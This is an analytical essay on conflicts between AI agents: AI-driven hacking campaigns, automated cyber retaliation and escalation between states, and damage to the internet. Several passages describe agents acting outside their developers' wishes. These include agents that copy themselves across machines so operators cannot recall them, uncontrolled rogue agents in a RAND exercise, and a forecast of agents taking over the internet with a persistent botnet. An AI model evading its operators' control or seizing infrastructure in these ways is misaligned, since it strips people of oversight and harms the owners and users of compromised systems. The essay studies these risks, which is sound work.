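There seems to be no published test of a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra against an equally strong AI defender. The contests with live AI opponents used older models, and the figures for the newest models come from tests against passive targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges against passive targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results are good evidence that attackers are improving quickly, but they can't show which side would win if both used the same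 model.

### One hacker and 1,200 websites

Real companies fall between a passive target and an AI defender, since most have some security but few watch every website closely. In October 2026, Reuters described a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins (carried by NDTV as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*).

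The hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the rest to the agents, which appeared to use both China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Over a few weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the models had cost about $5,000, or $50 for each site breached.

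Some of the agents' techniques impressed Fagerland. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit it.

Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, if any. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the site involved held only product support information. HuffPost Greece reports that in September the security firm Gambit Security recorded another campaign, in which agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card numbers.

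### How many parties could take part

Fagerland found the hacker by searching for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program for running groups of agents. The search turned up about two dozen copies in malicious use, so quite a few people are already running attacks of this kind. The number of others who could join them depends partly on open-weight models, since no company can cut off the people who use them.

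Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

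If the gap stays about the same, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run something like Astra in 2027. Fakti reports that AISI also thinks that could happen. Many more criminals and smaller states could then take part in a conflict between agents.

Rival AI systems wouldn't necessarily be evenly matched. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing in July, failed every time on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time only a few months later. A system half a year behind might never get into a hard target, though the gap matters much less against an ordinary company website.

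### Finding flaws and fixing them

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that the balance favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers, for example, need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. Defenders can design their own networks, watch what happens on them and recover from damage. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and found no single answer to which side AI will help.

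AI has helped some defenders find flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of using them. AI can also check how the parts of a network work together. One model found a five-step attack on AISI's cloud systems for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

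A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the defender knows about it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win decisively. This could be right in the long run, since every flaw defenders fix is one fewer for attackers to find, but it depends on how many flaws defenders find and how quickly they fix them.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender searches it first, and then an attacker with an equally good model searches for whatever is left. Each search has the same chance of finding any particular flaw, and the two searches are independent. The table gives the average number of flaws the attacker can use.

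| Chance of finding each flaw | If the defender fixes all it finds | If the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this example, better models help the attacker at first and the defender later if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, but they never help a defender that fixes only half. The numbers are invented, and two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help a defender that fixes them promptly. Still, the example shows why finding hundreds of flaws helps a defender only if somebody can fix them.

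### Speed

A fix can also help attackers, who may be able to find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new, then attack people who haven't updated. This used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code.

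Open-weight models can also exploit software flaws. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six Firefox releases by studying fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Fixing more flaws gives attackers more fixes to study, so Mozilla also needs to get the fixes to users quickly.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch within hours. Lohn lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among the things that slow defenders down, and a rushed patch can itself cause an outage. An agent defending its own servers might have fewer people to consult, so it could patch almost immediately. It would still have to avoid breaking the services it needs, which the agents in Balassone and colleagues' matches often failed to do.

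Starting early helped the defenders in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments. On the healthcare and government network, the defender used its 30-minute head start to add barriers before the attacker arrived. If the attacker had gone first, the defender might have had to remove an intruder that already held some of the passwords. This is some evidence for the first-strike advantage that can make rivals unwilling to settle, but the researchers didn't test giving the attacker a head start.

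### Choice of target and knowledge of the network

The hacker's agents broke into roughly one in twelve of the sites they tried. That rate is enough for an agent looking for computing power, because it can take any badly defended machines it finds. But an agent that wants to disable a specific rival has to get through that rival's defences, however good they are.

Knowing its own network should give a defender an advantage, but only if it is capable enough to use that knowledge. In the Alias Robotics experiments, the defenders had maps and passwords, while their opponents had to discover the layout as they went. The small model had the same information as Opus 4.6 but made poor use of it on the technology company's network. An agent running on stolen machines may not have much of this knowledge, and the rightful owner, or an intruder the agent has just evicted, could know those machines better.

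Defenders can also mislead an attacker. Oesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers detected that an attacker was an AI agent and altered their system's responses to make it fail. An attacker could similarly mislead a defending agent by feeding it false evidence of an intrusion.

Oesch and colleagues expect the worst-defended organisations to suffer most, because they can't afford good defences or don't know how to set them up. That seems likely even if the attackers are mainly targeting each other. An agent that needs more computing power may find it easier to take it from a poorly defended company than from a rival that patches quickly and fights back.

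## How automated retaliation could draw in states

Some of the poorly defended machines that agents take over will belong to power companies, ports and government departments. An agent may use them only for computing power, but a government that finds it there has to decide whether another state is attacking. So far people have made that decision, usually slowly. If governments leave it to software that can also retaliate, a fight between two agents could escalate into a conflict between two countries.

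### A false alarm, step by step

Suppose countries A and B both have software that responds to cyberattacks automatically. A criminal's AI agent breaks into a power company in A through a server it has hijacked in B.

1. A's system detects the break-in. The alarm is correct, but it doesn't reveal whether the intruder wants to cut off the electricity or mine cryptocurrency. An analyst who looked at what the intruder was doing could end the matter here.
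2. The system infers a source. The traffic comes from a server in B, so the system identifies B as the attacker. Waiting for investigators to examine the server would break the loop.
3. The system attacks the server. A rule that software may block traffic, but only a person may order an attack, would stop the loop here.
4. The counter-attack hits a third party. The server also schedules cargo at one of B's ports, and the port shuts down. A could still call B and admit the mistake, if anyone in A has noticed it.
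5. B's system detects the attack on the port. Nobody in B has done anything to A, so this looks like a first strike, and B's system answers before anyone can judge. An hour's delay would give the two governments time to talk.

After that, both sides are responding to real attacks. The fights in Anthropic's backend experiment also grew out of a wrong guess about sabotage.

The decision to counter-attack is probably the best one to reserve for a person. Blocking an intruder is urgent and fairly easy to undo, so automating it makes sense. Retaliation is rarely urgent, because its main purpose is to discourage later attacks, but it can be urgent when the victim can stop an attack only by disabling its source.

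Whether the exchange grows depends on how much damage each side does in return. If every response does 80% as much damage as the attack it answers, the tenth response does about a tenth as much as the original attack. If every response does 50% more damage than the attack it answers, the tenth does nearly 58 times as much as the original.

Even restrained responses can escalate a conflict if they hit bystanders. Suppose each response is 10% weaker than the attack it answers, but three in ten attacks also do equal damage to a bystander with the same kind of automated retaliation system. The total damage then grows by an average of 17% a round (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17).

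*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version of this in a scenario about military drones. Armed forces write their red lines into software, and each automated response crosses a more serious red line on the other side, until the fighting kills almost everyone. The scenario requires governments to leave overzealous rules in place through a series of smaller conflicts. That is a big assumption, though it matters less if the exchange is over in minutes.

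### MonsterMind

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents about the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a system of this kind, code-named MonsterMind, to *Wired* magazine in August 2014. According to the magazine's account, which appears on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website under Schneier (2014), *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks and block them from entering the country. Other programs had done that for decades, but MonsterMind would also counterattack with no human involvement.

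Snowden objected to automated retaliation because attackers usually work through innocent third parties. TheWrap's *Edward Snowden Cradles Flag for Wired Cover, Discusses Secret NSA Program* quotes him as saying, "These attacks can be spoofed." Somebody in China could make an attack look Russian, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

All these accounts go back to Snowden, but they differ on how far the programme had got. TheWrap describes software that could already counter-attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes a plan. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats blocking as the system's purpose and automatic retaliation as something it might do in future. This is decent evidence that people at the NSA considered automatic retaliation, but not that the United States ever used it.

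*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes a case in which a person stopped a possible escalation. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack, but he correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. Petrov had time to doubt the warning and the authority to act on his doubt. An official with 40 seconds to veto a counter-attack would have too little time to question the warning, so the authority to veto would be of little use.

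### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-measured case of automated systems setting one another off comes from finance. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of American shares and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The selling program was set to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

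That rule created a feedback loop. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought the fund's contracts for nine minutes, then began reselling them. Their selling added to the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In a hypothetical case, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 9,000 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume to 200,000 by trading contracts among themselves, the program would try to sell about 18,000, even without any new buyers.

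| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| About 2:41 | High-frequency traders start selling heavily |
| About 2:44 | They pass contracts back and forth among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | Remaining buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level early that day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
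| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to where it was before the drop |

The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, as Hammond and colleagues note. A five-second halt in E-mini trading ended the fall. The halt began automatically because pending orders would have moved the price too far. While it lasted, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, after the halt, as the market rose. The pause therefore broke the loop even though nobody had fixed or switched off the program that helped start it.

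People still disagree about who was to blame. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. This makes the example more relevant to retaliation, because programs can do great damage together even when each does roughly what its owner intended.

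The trading halt has no equivalent in cyberattacks, because the exchange could see every order and stop every trader at once, while nobody can pause all the attacks between two countries. Five seconds without trading does little harm, but a country that holds back while a rival's agent deletes its files may lose a great deal. The E-mini also recovered in less than half an hour, although more than 20,000 trades in other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. A wrecked power station could not be repaired that quickly.

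The comparison also exaggerates the speed of cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to break through AISI's hardest test network. To counter-attack within seconds, a state would have to flood the target with traffic or use access it had gained beforehand. Many exchanges would therefore leave time for people to intervene, unless governments had authorized the software to act without human approval.

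After the crash, American regulators made such pauses more common. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. A state could build a similar limit into its own retaliation system without anyone else's agreement, but its enemy might not pause.

### Agents that states build to attack

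States are automating more of their cyber operations. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of an operation against about 30 targets, Just Security reports. In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the United States promises to use agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted by Kraprayoon and Ee in *When AI runs the operations*). Private companies may also join in, as the US government is probably open to letting them run AI cyber operations on its behalf, according to a second Just Security article. Another country could then take a company's mistake for an attack by the United States.

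In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue that states will probably aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce a country. They also expect some states to want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the network. It would appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

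A dead hand would be particularly dangerous in a conflict between agents. Two unrelated agents fighting over shared infrastructure might accidentally cut a small country off from the internet, which is one of the conditions that would trigger the country's dead hand.

Dubber and Lazar also worry that a state might be unable to call its agent back. Unlike a drone that escapes its operators, an agent would not run out of fuel or ammunition. It can also copy itself, perhaps splitting its model across many machines and keeping spare copies of the parts. Defenders would have to find every piece. In the example of countries A and B, a phone call between the governments would help little if A could no longer stop its own agent.

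In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar found that AI tools could handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack but could not yet plan reliably. Agents have since planned and carried out whole break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face.

There is less evidence that an agent could be impossible to remove. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread across distant machines would run slowly, but they consider this an engineering problem. They argue that moving the model's large files would not necessarily give the agent away, because several past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes went unnoticed for some time. An agent on the open internet would still have to find enough suitable machines.

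Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon make a related argument in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026). Human hackers inside an enemy's network must weigh the value of staying hidden against the risk of discovery, which has limited even aggressive states. Agents could lie dormant across many industries and then delete data on a huge scale. As the agents become more reliable, their operators will want to give them more independence. Operators will also design agents to evade defences and keep working without support.

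An agent like that would be hard for its operator to stop, even if it never developed goals of its own and simply continued an attack after the reason for it had gone. Rosen and Kraprayoon cite NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine widely attributed to Russia, which paralysed companies around the world, including some in Russia. NotPetya did not use AI, so it supports their worry about spillover more than their worry about disobedience.

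Governments have a crude way to shut down agents that depend on a company's model. In mid-2026, a US export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively disabled both models for all customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A similar order during a crisis would also deprive defenders of the models, and it would not affect agents running on open-weight models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

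*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can keep the peace by threatening one another's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that built AI far more capable than anyone else's could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everybody if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

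The three think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. A rival's spies could steal a project's plans, and its hackers or insiders could corrupt the project's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or electricity, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Building underground would give some protection, but could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

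Sabotage could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that threatens sabotage would be attacking a project that hasn't harmed anyone yet, based on an estimate of how far along it is. That estimate may well be wrong, since every project has reasons to hide its progress from saboteurs.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a rival could misread sabotage and escalate. They want each side to make clear in advance what it would attack and when, to build large data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. But they also recommend covert attacks, partly because training results are so unpredictable that interference is hard to spot. A state whose training run fails because of an ordinary bug may therefore suspect sabotage, and if it retaliates automatically,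 it could start a cycle of retaliation even though no one had attacked it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an unrestrained race to provoke sabotage anyway, so they could reply that it is better for everyone to know the rules beforehand. If they are right, their plan would probably make careful governments more cautious, but it would do less to prevent accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks also co-wrote, quotes former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig's warning that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Deterrence also wouldn't work against an agent without an operator, because there would be no government to deter.

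### When officials can't tell who is attacking

People can also make bad decisions about retaliation, as the research organisation RAND found when it ran the same exercise four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

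The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

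These plans conflict. If the United States mobilised against China and then learned that a rogue AI was responsible, it would have antagonised the country whose help it needed most. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled.

Uncertainty also pushed the players towards stronger action when they couldn't rule out further attacks. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could protect itself by starting with these, without first deciding whom to blame.

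Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND also chose a scenario in which attribution would be hard, so the exercise can't show how often a real crisis would turn out this way. But attribution can be slow in practice. OpenAI didn't disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack until eight days after it ended, even though the two companies had no reason to go to war. The RAND players were also looking for someone who had attacked the United States, while in a fight between agents the damage might come from two parties that were targeting each other.

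European officials had similar trouble in exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials faced criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They wanted thresholds set in advance, and found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. Thresholds would help officials decide faster, but a government would also need them to program software to respond without human approval.

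### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

States have launched cyberattacks on one another for years without escalating into open war. Lohn relays the common view that the effects have mostly been small and reversible. Russia, for example, preferred conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine. Cyberattacks may even work as a "pressure release valve" by giving an angry government a less dangerous option than firing missiles.

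Destructive cyberattacks have not always led to military retaliation. NotPetya cost companies around the world billions of dollars, and their governments didn't respond with force. Stuxnet, a piece of malware, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and Iran didn't go to war over it. Iran's response is evidence against the claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a cyberattack that physically damages critical infrastructure is an act of war and brings a full military response.

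This is good evidence that governments don't want to go to war over a cyberattack. It is weaker evidence about automatic retaliation, because in those cases people chose the response and had time to consider it. The 26 deaths in RAND's exercise also go well beyond the small, reversible effects that Lohn describes. Still, software that can only attack computers can't start a conventional war by itself. Somebody would have to order a missile strike, and the record suggests that most leaders would hesitate.

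That hesitation would do less to protect the internet. One proposition Lohn examines is that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace, to new targets and more damaging attacks, but has not yet escalated out of it. Two states could keep their armies at home and still let their agents attack each other's networks for months, along with any cloud services or undersea cables they both use.

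## What the fighting would do to the internet

Worms, criminals and careless engineers have all knocked out large parts of the internet, and most of those parts were working again within hours or days. A fight between agents could do damage in the same ways, but it is harder to say whether the damage would last. In most of the earlier cases the cause soon went away, but two agents that keep attacking each other would keep causing new damage.

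The fighting could damage the internet in five main ways. Attack traffic could fill the links between networks, or a service that many sites depend on could go down. Routes could be false or disappear. Defenders could block too much, or break their own machines with a rushed update.

### Traffic that fills the links

The Slammer worm began spreading at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

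Earlier worms had to wait for a reply from each machine they contacted. The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed. Within about three minutes, infected machines were sending over 55 million packets a second, or roughly 180 gigabits a second. This traffic filled the outgoing links at infected sites, so other computers there also lost their connections. Some network equipment crashed. The disruption also affected Bank of America's cash machines and the terminals of an emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington.

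The damage was uneven, though. *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Impact on Internet Performance* (Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2003) measured roughly 2,350 paths between 49 sites and found that 40% of them became slower or lost data. A fifth of the sites accounted for 86% of the affected paths, so the trouble was mostly at the edges of the internet and not on its main links. The worst disruption ended within about four hours, and little remained after eight and a half.

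Copies of the Slammer worm also slowed one another's spread, because new infections had to share links that older ones had already filled. Agents that fought by flooding networks would have the same problem, because a flood cuts off the attacker's own machines at a site along with everyone else's.

Traffic of 180 gigabits a second is small by today's standards. The largest Aisuru attack of October 2025 was more than 160 times bigger. Network links can also carry more traffic now. John Kristoff, who helped run a university network when Slammer struck, argues in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that such an outbreak is now very unlikely to crash the internet as a whole. He concedes that insecure household devices could support a very large, fast worm.

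### Losing a service that many sites share

An attacker can do far more damage with the same traffic by aiming it at a service that others depend on. The 2016 attack on Dyn came from roughly 100,000 hijacked devices, not many more than Slammer infected. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, by Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, reports that the attack affected 178,000 domains and tens of millions of users.

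Telecompetitor's *Massive Mirai Botnet DNS DDoS Attack Highlights IoT Vulnerability* gives Dyn's timeline, in which the first attack lasted from 11:10 to 13:20 UTC and the second from 15:50 to 17:00, with some effects continuing until about 20:30. Computers that got no response from Dyn resent their requests, which added to the flood. These repeated requests also made it hard for Dyn's staff to tell attackers from customers, since requests from both came from addresses all over the world.

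Dyn may not have been the intended victim. The same botnet was attacking PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day, and the Dyn addresses that it flooded handled PlayStation's domain names. If the attacker was targeting a gaming company, the outages at Netflix, Twitter and other sites were side effects.

Rival Mirai operators also flooded each other. Over about five months, Mirai devices attacked 47 of the 484 addresses the operators used to control their botnets. This is probably the closest thing on record to the fighting in the scenario, and it seems to have done much less harm than the attacks on Dyn. The operators were mostly attacking each other's rented servers, which few other people needed.

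If such an attack took out one big provider, it could disable much of the web in one country and have little effect in another. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (Kumar, Asif and colleagues, 2021) studied the 500 most popular websites in each of 50 countries. Depending on the country, between 15% and 80% of the sites relied on an outside company for domain names, for content delivery (keeping copies of a site close to its users) or for the certificates that prove a site is genuine.

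Sites can protect themselves by using two providers. If each provider fails at random 0.1% of the time, a site that can run on either will lose both at once for only about 30 seconds a year. This holds only if the failures are independent. They won't be if both providers rent servers from the same cloud company, or if an agent that wants the site offline attacks both.

Cloud services can fail without an attack. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* describes how a software bug at Amazon in October 2025 caused a 15-hour outage in services that relied on one of its databases. Two of Amazon's own programs were updating the same address record, as they were meant to. One ran slowly and overwrote the current version with an old one. The other then deleted the old version because it was out of date, which left the record blank.

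### False and missing routes

Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the more specific one. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a dead-end route for some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked abroad, and because it was more specific than YouTube's own, it made the site unreachable from much of the world for about two hours. Many networks now check announcements against signed records of who may make them, which should catch a mistake this simple.

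Missing routes can do even more damage. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut the links between Facebook's data centres. Facebook had programmed its domain name servers to withdraw their own routes whenever they lost contact with the data centres, because this normally meant that one server had a problem. This time all the servers lost contact and withdrew their routes at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with about 3.5 billion monthly users between them, went offline for around six hours. Some engineers had to go to the data centres in person because the failure had also disabled their usual tools.

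Routing can suffer even if nobody attacks it. During the Slammer worm attack, Aldridge and colleagues saw routing messages increase 30- to 60-fold and then subside slowly. Every time a network's connection failed or recovered, routers elsewhere had to update their routes. *Analysis of BGP Update Surge during Slammer Worm Attack* found that two small networks, which announced less than 0.25% of all routes, generated over 6% of the messages in BGP, the system that networks use to exchange routes. A fight between agents inside a few small networks could therefore make extra work for routers everywhere.

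### Blocking by defenders

Within an hour of Slammer's release, many sites were blocking all messages of the type the worm sent to port 1434. A port number tells a computer which program a message is for, and 1434 was the port used by the program Slammer attacked. Moore and colleagues found that the filters relieved the overloaded links but came far too late to stop the worm from spreading.

The defenders against Slammer were lucky that hardly anyone needed port 1434 for anything important. Moore and colleagues argue that if the worm had used the port for domain name lookups or web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Agents are likely to use ordinary web connections and popular cloud services, so defenders may have to choose between letting an attack continue and cutting off their own customers.

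Some large network operators refused to filter the worm's traffic in 2003. They saw their job as delivering whatever traffic they received, and they had enough capacity to handle it. They avoided blocking anyone by mistake, but they also passed the worm's traffic on to smaller networks that couldn't handle it.

Filters can also remain long after the attack ends. Twenty years after Slammer, Kristoff watched about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and saw no copies of it. Yet the APNIC article shows that a server at Northwestern University still didn't answer a domain name query sent from port 1434, though it answered the same query from port 1433. Few people will ever notice, since a computer has tens of thousands of ports to choose from, and nobody had much reason to remove the filter.

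At another university, Kristoff used a more selective measure, limiting how much traffic of Slammer's type each part of the network could send out. The limit was set at a level that ordinary programs never reached, so an infected machine would hit it and reveal the infection while everyone else could keep working. This worked well when staff maintained the limits, but they didn't always do so.

An AI defender could make the same mistakes faster. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one AI defender protected 30 machines by making every server unreachable. In the extreme case, a government might try to shut down the internet to stop the fighting.

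### Rushed and faulty updates

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a file meant to help its software recognise a newly observed attack technique. The file crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million machines, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

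Machines that crash every time they start can't easily download a fix, so people had to repair many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July, six days later, that over 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

A fight between agents would give defenders reason to send out many urgent updates. Whenever an agent used a new exploit, everyone running the same software would need a fix before other agents copied the attack, leaving little time for careful testing. A fix can also do harm by arriving too fast, as when the Welchia worm clogged networks while installing Microsoft's patch.

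Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in BBC Science Focus that using AI to patch existing code will make the code messy and hard to understand, and will create more vulnerabilities. That may be too pessimistic about the newest models, but Balassone and colleagues' matches offer some support for it, since fewer than half of the AI defenders that fixed a flaw also kept all their services running.

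### Outages, degradation and closed networks

The Slammer, Dyn, Facebook and CrowdStrike outages were all short, though some affected millions or billions of people. An attacker needs to succeed only once to cause an outage. Engineers then find and remove the cause, and the internet is much as it was before.

Degradation requires sustained attacks. The effects of the Dyn attacks lasted about nine hours, or 0.1% of a year. If a service had an outage like that every week, it would be down more than 5% of the time, and businesses that relied on it would have to plan around it. Slammer couldn't have sustained attacks like that, because one simple filter could block its traffic. Agents that change their methods when blocked might manage it, if they still had machines to attack from and something to fight over.

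Damage that people can't find could also degrade the internet. Moore and colleagues point out that people noticed Slammer because it searched constantly for new victims. If it had stopped after ten minutes, investigators would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. After a fight between agents, the internet might be as fast as before but much less trustworthy, because the owner of any machine that either side had controlled would have to wonder whether it still contained a backdoor.

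The internet would split if enough people closed their parts of it. A website can demand a login, a company can accept traffic only from partners it knows, and a country can filter everything that crosses its border. These barriers could outlast the fighting, because people might still believe that opening up again was too risky or, as with the port 1434 filters, never get round to removing them.

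Each website that closes can also make others more likely to close. Suppose 70% of the traffic to open websites comes from people and 30% from bots. If half of the people move to closed services and all the bots stay, the bots' share rises to 46%. The remaining open sites then spend more of their money serving bots, and have more reason to close.

Something like this has already started without any fighting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking such programs by default for new customers. The cost of the traffic is only part of the reason, since many publishers want AI companies to pay for their work and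 would probably have put up barriers anyway.

These sites are mostly shutting out bots, not people, and a shop or newspaper that makes itself hard to visit loses business. So the evidence is far from showing that the internet is breaking apart. But if hostile agents became common, site owners would already have the tools to shut them out, and some would accidentally shut out people or useful agents too.

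### Amodei's forecast of a takeover

The best-known recent forecast of lasting damage concerns one coalition of agents, not a war between several. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a coalition more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, with equally little regard for what its developers wanted, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months. The essay appeared in September 2026, so this would happen between March and September 2027. It puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

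For comparison, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Even $200 billion would be about 37 times as much. Only a persistent botnet, one that held a great many important machines for a long time, could do that much damage.

The forecast is also more cautious than some of the headlines about it. Amodei describes what such a coalition might be able to do but gives no probability that it will happen. He uses the possibility to argue that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

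Security specialists were mostly unconvinced. Sabin (2026) collected their replies for Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet has so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, found the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei hadn't explained how it would happen.

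Rob T. Lee's two constraints apply here too. Companies can cut off attackers who use their models, and other attackers need computing power. The Hugging Face agents didn't have to pay for computing power because they ran on OpenAI's computers.

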